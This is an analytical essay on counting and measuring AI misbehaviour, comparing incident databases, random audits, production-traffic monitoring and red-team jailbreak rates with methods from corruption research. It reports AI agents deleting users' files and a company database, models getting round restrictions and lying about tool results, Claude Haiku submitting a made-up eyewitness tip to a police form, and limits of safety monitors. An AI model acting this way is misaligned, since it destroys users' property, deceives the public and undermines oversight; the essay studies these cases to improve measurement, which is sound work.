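Atherton and McGregor say the database records public allegations without establishing whether they are true. Editors write "reportedly" or "allegedly" in the titles, and they keep "allegedly" when a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify the record or remove it. This seems the right policy for a database meant to give early warning, because a court may take years to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide. But the total will include some allegations that turn out to be wrong. Escresa and Picci accepted the same risk. Only 444 of their 796 cases had ended in a guilty finding or a fine, and they counted the rest because bribery is so hard to prove.

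The database's contents also depend on where its editors look. Between May and July 2026 they added 148 incidents, at least 15 of them from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) explains that reports of fake election videos there led the editors to look more closely at the local press and then search back through older coverage. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 new records on political manipulation. A similar search in any other small country might have found just as many, so one can't conclude from the totals alone that political deepfakes surged that summer or that Kosovo had an exceptional problem with them.

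### How the OECD's monitor turned 698 incidents into one

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger collection with far less human work. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor takes news from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then labels each AI-related group as an incident if harm has occurred, or as a hazard if it might occur. The OECD accepts that these are probably only a subset of all incidents.

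This works reasonably well when a news story is about one event, but fails when the story is about a study of many events. In March 2026, newspapers covered Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection of 698 incidents from X. The monitor logged the coverage as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

Each step did what its designers intended. Event Registry grouped 15 articles about one event, the publication of the study. Seven were from Greek outlets, and one was a post on an American political forum. The labelling software then checked each article for harm by an AI system. It labelled 14 as incidents because they described deleted emails and deceived users. It labelled the other a hazard, on the grounds that no direct harm had been reported, although it was about the same study. The monitor recorded the whole group as one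 incident from late March, though the events described had come to light over five months.

A count of one is strange whichever way an editor prefers to count. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, a study that reports only a pattern is an "issue" and adds nothing to the number of incidents. An editor counting the individual events would have added several hundred, after removing duplicates. The monitor would have added one whether the study had found seven incidents or 70,000. The same thing happened with the 300-odd cases from July, described earlier.

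The AI Incident Database has separate records for some of the events. One covers the agent that attacked a matplotlib volunteer in a blog post. Another covers Ars Technica, a technology news site, which retracted an article about the attack after presenting AI-generated text in it as quotations from the volunteer. A person had to read the stories to see that these were two different incidents.

### Why the yearly totals keep rising

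The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, 55% more than the 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its annual report on AI. The yearly number was below 100 in every year before 2022. The OECD's monitor counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Most of that gap must come from differences in method, since both collections cover AI incidents worldwide.

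Stanford HAI describes both series as showing a sharp increase in reported incidents, which is accurate only with the word "reported". Use of AI also grew very quickly in the same period. For example, the number of support conversations estimated by Mengesha and colleagues tripled between 2024 and 2025. If all use of AI had tripled, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean that recorded incidents per use had fallen by almost half. Nobody knows how much total use of AI grew, and it isn't obvious what unit to measure it in.

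Journalists' interest changes as well. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton attributes the rise partly to closer media scrutiny. An analysis by the AI Incident Database found that coverage of robot incidents dropped after 2018 while reports on self-driving cars grew rapidly, which may reflect a shift in reporters' interest as much as a change in the incidents themselves.

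The OECD has tried to correct for this by comparing incidents with all news about AI. It reports on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, even as their number has grown. A conference talk on the same data, *AI Incidents Analysis and Trends* (2026), described the share as stable. Either way, reporters aren't devoting more of their AI coverage to things going wrong. But the share doesn't measure how often AI systems fail, because more stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it without making any chatbot safer.

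Shares can also mislead when researchers compare one kind of harm with another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. Some themes made up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. As with the rated Claude conversations, a theme's share can change just because the others do, so privacy's share could fall even if the number of privacy cases did not. The OECD presents its results as trends in coverage, and they cannot show more than that.

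The totals for past years also change, because editors keep adding old incidents. In the summer of 2026, for example, they added Google's failure to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the Turkish earthquake of February 2023. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) therefore warns that figures for past years may not match the database's latest ones.

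And many of the incidents aren't misbehaviour by AI systems at all. Atherton sorts new records by theme, and grouping those themes gives a rough division:

| New records | February to April 2026 | May to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly misuse by people | 54 (50%) | 64 (43%) |
| Mostly errors or misbehaviour by AI | 33 (30%) | 48 (32%) |
| Mixed or unclear | 22 (20%) | 36 (24%) |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

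Misuse here means scams, political manipulation, sexual deepfakes and, in the earlier period, cyberattacks. Errors include invented citations, dangerous conversations with chatbots, robotaxi accidents and, in the earlier period, agents that damaged their users' files. Atherton's later roundup puts agents and cyberattacks in one group, so for that period they are under "mixed". The categories can also overlap. If someone plans a stabbing with ChatGPT's help, that is misuse by the person and may also be misbehaviour by the model.

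Only about a third of new records clearly concern something an AI system did wrong. The fastest growth has been in cases of people using AI maliciously, mainly for scams and disinformation, which Booth reports have risen eightfold since 2022. In a deepfake scam, the software has often done exactly what its user asked, and better software makes such scams more convincing. The total number of records could therefore keep rising even if AI systems became much more reliable.

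### The missing denominator

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms means nothing without the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the harms, detection may have improved, or companies may have deployed twice as many systems. Each explanation calls for a different policy, but the count alone is not enough to tell which is correct.

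Santoro gives driverless cars as an example of a field where the problem hardly exists, since regulators can compare crashes per million miles between companies or years. This is a big advantage, but some miles are riskier than others. A company that drives at night in crowded city centres will probably have more crashes per mile than one that sticks to quiet suburbs. The crash rate also leaves out failures that don't cause a crash. For example, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. To calculate a rate for such obstructions, a regulator would need to know how often robotaxis meet ambulances.

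In most other fields, people can't even agree on what to count. Almost all of the largest American companies use software to sort job applications, Santoro notes, but that isn't the number of hiring decisions the software influences, which nobody publishes. Medicine is harder still, because there are at least three reasonable denominators. A regulator could count every output of an AI system, including risk scores that no doctor reads. It could count only the decisions in which a doctor responded to the system's advice, or it could count all patient encounters in which an AI system was running. The choice can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example of two hospitals:

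| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed | 20 | 10 |
| AI outputs | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Decisions made with AI advice | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harms per 100,000 outputs | 4 | 10 |
| Harms per 1,000 decisions | 1 | 2 |
| Harms per 1,000 encounters | 2 | 1 |

Hospital B uses AI less, so it has fewer harms in total and half as many per encounter, but it has twice as many per decision in which a doctor takes the system's advice. A patient choosing a hospital would care about the rate per encounter, while an engineer judging the software would care about the rate per decision. Santoro thinks hospitals could count these decisions if their record systems marked which ones AI had influenced, but most don't yet. Even then, showing that AI had caused the harm would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors worked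 without it.

A count without a denominator can still be informative, so Santoro goes slightly too far in calling it uninterpretable. One confirmed case proves that a failure can happen. If incidents rose tenfold while nobody thought use had more than doubled, something other than use would have changed. But as the example of the two assistants showed, even dividing by use gives the wrong answer if people notice a larger share of one product's failures than of another's.

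Escresa and Picci's method suggests a partial solution to both problems. Courts that punish lawyers for AI-invented citations don't depend on AI companies for their evidence, so they are outside recorders, much like American prosecutors of bribery in China. Researchers could survey lawyers about which AI tools they use and compare each tool's share of use with its share of the court cases. If a tool had 20% of the use and 40% of the cases, it would merit investigation. The comparison would mislead if careless lawyers preferred a particular tool, and many filings don't show which tool the lawyer used. Booth reports that the developer is unknown in more than a third of all incidents in the database since 2023.

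### What incident databases are good for

The databases are best at showing that a new kind of harm exists. In early 2026, Atherton noticed a cluster of AI agents destroying things they were supposed to look after. One agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS while working on a task in its test environment. Another allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while organising a desktop. A third reportedly wiped a user's entire D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache. There were only seven records of this general kind in three months, far too few to estimate a rate, but a developer can decide without one that an agent should ask before it deletes something it can't restore.

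Investigators can also follow up a named case by asking the company for its logs, interviewing the person affected and finding out which permissions the agent had. The database alone often doesn't show the cause. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme for classifying technical causes, with labels for how confident the classifier is, but in 2024 it covered only 188 of more than 750 incidents. News reports of self-driving car accidents often lacked the technical details needed to distinguish one failure from another.

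Atherton and McGregor warn that a lack of recorded incidents in a country or an industry doesn't show that none happened there. A company choosing between two AI products can learn from the database what went wrong with each, and perhaps how to guard against it, but it shouldn't choose the one with fewer entries for that reason alone. That product may be safer, or it may just have fewer users and less press attention.

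## Checking a random sample: public works and production traffic

Surveys, complaints and incident databases depend on somebody noticing an event and being willing to report it. An audit doesn't, because the auditor picks some roads, grants or conversations, preferably at random, and examines each one whether or not anyone has complained.

How inspectors choose which projects to check matters as much as how they check them. An inspector who visits only villages with rumours of theft will find a lot of it, and one who goes where officials are most welcoming will probably find little. If inspectors pick 500 roads at random from a whole country and find theft on 100 of them, the national share of roads with theft is about 20%, give or take 3.5 percentage points. That margin depends on how many roads they check and hardly at all on how many the country has.

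A case count depends on the unknown shares of events that are noticed, reported and accepted, while an audit depends only on the share that the checker detects. Checkers miss some events too, but they can measure the share they detect by trying their method on cases where the answer is already known, as Olken did by building test roads with known amounts of gravel.

### Threatening Indonesian villages with an audit

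The Javanese roads that engineers dug up were part of a larger experiment. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2006) tested whether the threat of an audit would reduce theft in 608 villages, each about to build a road. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In randomly chosen areas, a member of the research team told villagers that the agency would certainly audit their project. The announcement came after the village had won its grant but before anyone had bought materials.

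Prosecutions were rare, but the auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting, and officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public. To show that the threat was real, auditors visited one village in each chosen area during construction.

Olken assigned the audits to whole subdistricts, because a village head who heard that auditors were coming to the next village might have become more careful too. Olken's own engineers, rather than the auditors, collected the data by surveying the roads in villages with and without the threat of an audit. Nobody told the villagers about this survey until the engineers arrived, so officials couldn't prepare for it as they could for an audit.

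On average, about 24% of spending was missing. Making an audit certain reduced this by about 8 percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant of $8,800. This is a large effect for a country where many people would have expected the auditors to take bribes.

Almost 20% of the money was still missing in villages that knew the auditors were coming. The auditors seldom found proof of theft, and the vast majority of their findings concerned procedure. Villages where they found more problems tended to have more money missing by the engineers' measure, so the audits picked up something. But an official with good paperwork could probably still leave out some of the gravel without being caught.

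In villages facing an audit, project officials also gave more of the paid jobs to their own relatives. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that one kind of corruption can replace another. The 8 points are a fair estimate of the fall in missing money, but they may therefore overstate the fall in corruption as a whole.

The experiment also tested whether villagers could do the checking. In some villages, Olken's team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in others it also attached an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers submitted hundreds of comments per village. Neither the invitations nor the forms measurably reduced the total amount of money missing.

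The invitations reduced missing wages, since workers had an obvious reason to check that they got paid. They had no effect on materials, which made up about three quarters of spending and which each villager could leave for someone else to check. The comment forms helped in some cases, but only when schools handed them out, because village leaders could otherwise steer the forms towards their supporters. So complaints can fail even when a researcher makes complaining easy and anonymous.

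### Brazil, Uganda and Aceh

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began using a public lottery to choose municipalities for audit. Auditors examined each town's federal grants and inspected the works. The lottery sometimes drew the same town twice, so in a 2018 study Avis, Ferraz and Finan could compare towns being audited for the second time with towns being audited for the first. Only chance determined which towns had been audited before, so any difference was probably due to the earlier audit. That audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and raised the chance of legal action by about 20%.

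The 8% reduction in Brazil is much smaller than Olken's 8 percentage points, a cut of roughly 30%. But the two figures measure different effects, because Olken's villagers knew that an audit was coming, while a Brazilian mayor whose town had already been audited faced only the usual odds of another audit.

In a 2004 study of Uganda, Reinikka and Svensson compared the grants the central government had paid out for primary schools with the records of 250 schools. Between 1991 and 1995, the schools received on average only 13% of the money, and most received nothing. The comparison doesn't show where the missing money went, and district officials may have spent some of it on other public services. According to Olken, the missing share in a later round of the Ugandan survey was similar to the one in Java.

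Observers rode with truck drivers in Aceh whether or not a driver had complained, though their trips weren't a random sample of all traffic in the province. At the time, the army was withdrawing from Aceh after a peace agreement, and checkpoints were closing. Olken and Barron (2009) found that the average payment at the remaining checkpoints rose, so counting checkpoints alone would have overstated how much drivers saved.

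### What audits cost and what they miss

Physical audits take a lot of work, and Olken's engineers had to dig several thousand holes. But *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2005), an earlier version of the study, concludes that the government's audits saved more than they cost. They worked best where the village head faced a close election. Audits may be much less effective where the people they catch have nothing to lose.

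Every audit also has a limited scope. The engineers measured theft in the villages, so they would have missed kickbacks that officials took at district or national level. Brazil's auditors looked at federal money, so their audits didn't cover mayors who stole local taxes.

### Sampling conversations

A developer can audit an AI system using conversations that are usually already stored on its servers. It draws a random sample, and a grader, usually another language model, decides whether each conversation contains misbehaviour. Anthropic's study of disempowering conversations used roughly this method.

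Rarity is the main difficulty. Missing gravel was common in Java, but a developer may be looking for something that happens once in 10,000 conversations. A sample of a few thousand will probably contain no examples at all, which doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding nothing in n conversations is

chance of no events = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with finding nothing is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the limit is where pn = 3:

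95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Conversations checked, with no events found | True rate could still be | Events a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

Estimating a rate takes more data than ruling out a high one. With 100 events in the sample, the margin of error is about ±20% of the estimate. If 1 conversation in 10,000 contains an event, a developer needs a million conversations to find 100 events.

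The calculations also assume that the conversations are independent. If one company's agent runs the same task 5,000 times, those sessions will tend to succeed or fail together, and the sample contains less information than its size suggests. Olken had the same problem with neighbouring villages and widened the margins of error to allow for it.

A developer can make better use of the same effort by sampling risky topics more heavily. Suppose misbehaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and half of the cases are in the 1% of conversations about medication. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would contain about two cases. If the developer instead sampled 10,000 conversations about medication and 10,000 about everything else, it would expect around 50 cases from the first group, and could then weight each group by its share of all conversations. It would probably find one case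 or none in the second group, so it would still know little about the other 99% of conversations.

### When most alarms are false

Graders also make mistakes, and for rare events the mistakes can outnumber the real cases. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real misbehaviour that it flags, and its specificity is the share of clean conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Take a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, which sounds excellent. In a million conversations, it would produce roughly these results:

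| | Misbehaviour | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags about 11 conversations in every 10,000, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags (90 of 1,090) are correct. A developer that published the share of flagged conversations would make its product look far worse than it is.

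If the developer knows how often the grader errs, it can correct for this. The observed rate is the real cases that the grader catches plus the clean conversations that it wrongly flags:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00009 ÷ 0.899, which gives back 1 in 10,000.

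When events are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed specificity. If the developer believed that the specificity was 99.95%, the same flags would imply a rate of 6.6 in 10,000, more than six times too high. If it believed 99.89%, the estimated rate would be slightly below zero. To tell such similar specificities apart, people would have to label a lot of clean conversations by hand. Even in 10,000 of them, a grader with 99.9% specificity would raise about ten false alarms and one with 99.95% about five, and chance could easily hide that difference.

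It is usually better to have people, or a slower and more careful grader, read everything the first grader flagged. Reading 1,090 conversations is manageable and would remove most of the false alarms.

The ten missed cases are harder to find, because they are scattered among nearly a million conversations that nobody has a reason to open. If the developer read 10,000 of those and found nothing, the 3/n rule would still allow up to 300 missed cases in the million, three times the real total. The alternative is to plant known cases and see how many the grader catches, much as the engineers used test roads. But while the gravel in a test road is much the same as in a real one, invented examples of misbehaviour are probably more obvious than real ones.

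Published rates can be much lower than 1 in 10,000. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the safety findings for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, reports results from the company's own monitoring. It found that the model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses) and was clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%, or 1 in 500,000. At that rate, a grader with 99.9% specificity would raise at least 500 false alarms for every real case, so a figure this low is believable only if the flagged completions went through a much stricter check.

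The rate of misbehaviour also depends on whether it is measured per completion or per task. An agent may need 200 completions to finish one long task. If 1 completion in 10,000 got round a restriction, and the cases were spread evenly, about 2% of such tasks would contain one. A user who hands an agent a day's work would care more about the rate per task.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

OpenAI has used this kind of monitoring on the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning after each session ends and passes suspicious cases to people. Over five months, the system covered tens of millions of tasks and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised no alerts at the top level.

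If the total was 30 million tasks, there was one moderate alert for every 30,000. The rate of spontaneous misbehaviour could be well below this, because many of the alerts came from tests, or higher if the monitor missed a lot.

The absence of top-level alerts is more informative than it would be in a small sample, because the monitor read nearly all the traffic. As a forecast for similar work, 30 million tasks without an event would put the rate below about 1 in 10 million, assuming the monitor recognises every serious case. If it recognised only half of them, the limit would be 1 in 5 million. Neither limit would cover a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor never recognised.

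The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported themselves. This is a useful check because the employees' reports didn't come from the monitor, but it is a fairly easy one to pass. Employees report what they notice, and a monitor is most valuable when it catches what they miss. The monitor also runs on one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which may accept the same mistaken reasoning as the agents it monitors.

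The counts also don't measure how often agents misbehave in customers' production traffic. OpenAI's engineers know these agents unusually well and give them unusual work. They may lead an agent to misbehave more often than an ordinary programmer would, or they may be better at preventing it.

### A murder tip that nobody read

An audit can also fail because the checker leaves out records that should have been checked. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan omitted a set of transcripts that should have been included, and that set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic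 noticed the omission only in August, while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four again is encouraging, but four incidents are a small test of a search. A method that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

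A month later Anthropic published another review, this time of milder problems. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

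In one of them, Anthropic instructed the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form requesting information about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that, late in the evening of 18 July, the model filled in the form with a made-up eyewitness account and sent it. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs 72 days later, on 28 September.

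The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then searched the website's records and found the tip, which the site had marked as spam and never forwarded.

Probably no one else could have reported this. No user could have complained, because the model was working through tasks it had made up. The victim's family didn't know the tip existed. Even if a detective had opened it, they would have seen a statement from a supposed witness and had no particular reason to suspect an AI system. A survey, a complaint site or an incident database would have recorded nothing, and the only evidence connecting the tip with Claude was in Anthropic's logs.

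Those logs were useful only once somebody searched them, and that took ten weeks. The review lists examples without giving a rate, and it covers Anthropic's own tests and internal work rather than its customers' conversations. It shows that a released model can do this, but measuring how often agents send false statements to public bodies on behalf of paying customers would require a sample of customer traffic.

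### Who can do the checking

In Brazil, a federal agency draws the lottery and audits the mayors, but AI developers more or less audit themselves, because only they and some of the companies that build on their models have the traffic. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an AI evaluator, shows how much outsiders depend on what developers publish. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which its compilers believe happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post, most likely because Anthropic publishes more.

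Developers can't see everything either. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the developer from keeping their conversations, and developers can't sample conversations with downloadable models that people run on their own computers. Even inside OpenAI, a little under 0.1% of coding traffic, mostly from custom set-ups, wasn't monitored. A gap that small would matter only if agents behaved far worse there. With 30 million tasks, about 30,000 would be unmonitored, and even if one in 300 of those deserved a moderate alert, that would add only 100 alerts to the 1,000. The gap for consumer and business products is probably much larger, and the people who ask for the most privacy may use AI for different things from everyone else.

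Graders such as OpenAI's also rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and that reasoning may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

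## Red-team and test failure rates compared with behaviour in use

Auditors can't sample a model's production traffic until it is deployed. Developers want to know earlier how the model will behave, so they give it test prompts and count the failures. Some police forces test their officers in a similar way, by staging a bribe offer and watching what the officer does.

### Undercover tests of officials

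For *Corruption and Inequality at the Crossroad* (2010), Fried, Lagunes and Venkataramani hired four men to make illegal left turns in front of traffic police in Mexico City. The drivers visited 12 crossings in random order and told any officer who stopped them that they hadn't known the turn was illegal. The officer could then write a ticket, give a warning or hint at a bribe with a phrase such as "Together we can fix this."

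Officers stopped the driver in 21 of 42 encounters. They asked for a bribe 13 times, gave a warning 8 times and never wrote a ticket. Yet when the researchers interviewed officers, most said at first that police always write a ticket after a stop, so a survey of officers would have missed nearly everything the test found.

The test worked because the officers didn't know about it and the situation was ordinary. In trial runs, the researchers also tried driving without a licence plate and talking on the phone while driving, but no officer stopped them, so they chose an offence that police did enforce. Drivers who returned in the afternoon skipped any crossing where they saw an officer they had already met. But the 13 bribe requests in 21 stops came from illegal left turns at a few busy crossings, so they don't show how often the city's police ask for bribes in general.

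*Does Corruption Produce Unsafe Drivers?* (Bertrand, Djankov and colleagues, 2006) went further and compared an undercover test with what happened to real applicants for driving licences in Delhi. Six actors, each following one of six scripts, approached 224 agents, private go-betweens who help people to get licences. Every agent who heard that the actor couldn't drive and had no time to learn offered to get him a licence anyway. Only half offered to help when the actor had no proof of address, and only 5% when he couldn't return to the licensing office to hand in his forms.

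The researchers had also followed 822 real applicants, whose experience indicates whether agents could deliver the licences they offered. Among those who got a licence without an agent, 94% took the official driving test at least once, compared with 12% of those who hired one. Agents' customers were also much more likely to fail a surprise driving test that the researchers gave them afterwards. The undercover test had therefore measured something that also happened in real applications, although it tested the agents and not the officials behind them. Only seven applicants reported bribing an official directly.

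Other undercover tests have worked less well. *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises on police reform, describes a review of 40 random tests in New York in 1996. In 15 of them, the officers didn't seem to notice the bait, for instance because they never got out of the patrol car. Counting these tests as passes would make the force look more honest than it is, since officers can't steal money they haven't seen.

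Officers can also recognise a test. The Commission to Combat Police Corruption's *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001) found that New York's random tests had become too routine and that officers might recognise them. The police department replied that even easily identifiable tests discouraged misconduct. Both could be right. Officers who think any lost wallet might be a test have a reason to hand in every wallet, but if they can tell staged wallets from real ones, the pass rate is weak evidence of what they do with the real ones.

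Failure rates from different forces are hard to compare as well. In New South Wales, officers failed 37% of 90 tests in 1999, according to DCAF. In New York, they failed 54 of 486 tests (11%) in 2002. New York's officers may have been more honest, or a smaller share of the tests there may have been aimed at officers already under suspicion. Forces often target tests this way, with bait that matches the suspicion, and a force that does so more often will record more failures.

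### How a red-team rate is made

A red-team failure rate depends on which prompts the testers choose, how many attempts they make with each, and how a grader judges the answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that published rates are often measured so differently that readers can learn little about which system is safer by comparing them. They look mainly at jailbreaks, which reword a forbidden request or change a model's settings so that the model complies.

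Some prompts in published tests aren't harmful. One study reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in getting two OpenAI models to break the company's rules on political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests behind that figure and found that one would clearly break the rules if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. The same study's "adult content" prompts included a request for tips on using dating apps, which a model could answer without misbehaving, though the test would count the answer as a failure.

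The number of attempts can matter even more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success when p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

The last row comes from a real comparison. The developers of one jailbreak reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for a rival method. But their method had 392 attempts at each request, while the rival had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

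They also put 160 requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, and it complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, a single attempt had worked 31% of the time, and the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

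Two models with the same single-attempt rate can also behave very differently when testers repeat their requests. Suppose testers send the same 100 requests to each model. Model A has a 1% chance of complying on each attempt at any request, while model B always complies with one request and never with the other 99. Both have a single-attempt rate of 1%. If the testers try each request 100 times, A will comply at least once with about 63 of them, and B with only one.

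Chouldechova and colleagues found a pattern like A's when they raised the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of succeeding instead of almost none.

Grading errors can also distort the comparison. In one of the paper's examples, a grader that is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems gives one a failure rate of 46% and the other 60%.

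Even a carefully made red-team rate covers only part of what users experience:

production rate = share of difficult conversations × failure rate on those + share of ordinary conversations × failure rate on those

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 resembles a red-team prompt, and the model fails in 20% of those conversations. That adds 2 failures per 100,000 conversations. If ordinary conversations add another 10, the failure rate in use is 12 per 100,000. An update that halves the red-team failure rate would lower this only to 11, while one that doubles failures in ordinary conversations would raise it to 22 without changing the red-team rate.

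### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares how well two methods forecast a new model's behaviour in real use. One method relies on a set of difficult prompts that the company already used in release decisions. These are real user messages that had previously led a model to misbehave, so the method resembles a police force's tests of officers with complaints against them.

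The other is deployment simulation, or replay. The researchers pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and delete everything after it in the conversation. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grader checks that reply for misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can compare the forecast rate of misbehaviour with the observed rate.

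They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of a tool. The difficult prompts covered only nine of the 11 content categories.

The sample of "real use" covers only ordinary chats with the "Thinking" versions of OpenAI's models, which reason before they answer, and only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, its coding agent Codex, and all traffic from other companies' software.

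The first thing the comparison shows is how far a test rate can be from a production rate. GPT-5.1 failed 15.9% of the difficult prompts about hate, but produced hateful content in only 38 of every 100,000 real replies, a rate about 400 times lower. Nobody expected the two to match, since OpenAI had picked the prompts for their difficulty. The more useful question is whether the test rate and the production rate move together from one model to the next:

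| Category and releases | Failures on difficult prompts | Replay, per 100,000 replies | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 15.9% to 2.1% | 37.9 to 27.6 | 38.0 to 17.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 26.1 to 14.3 | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 0% to 0% | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 4.6 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 56.2 to 37.8 | 53.0 to 88.7 |

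For hate, both methods correctly predicted a fall. For violent wrongdoing, the difficult prompts suggested that GPT-5.1 was more than twice as bad as GPT-5, but the rate in real use fell by nearly half. Both methods' predictions for sexual content were wrong.

In 13 of these 27 comparisons, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Over all 27, replay was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

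The gap of 12 to 7 is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the difficult prompts' six misses. No model failed any of the difficult prompts in that category, so the test couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, replay's lead narrows to 9 to 7 out of 10. But the extremism result is still a fair criticism of the difficult prompts, because a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen a perfect record for four releases in a row while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again.

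Replay also predicted the rates themselves, usually fairly closely. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. Replay's best forecast was probably for lying about tools, which GPT-5.2 had done in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Replay predicted a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

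### Where replay failed

The researchers also compared replay with a much simpler forecast, that every category would stay at the previous model's rate. Replay did not beat it. They scored each forecast by how probable it had made the actual result:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

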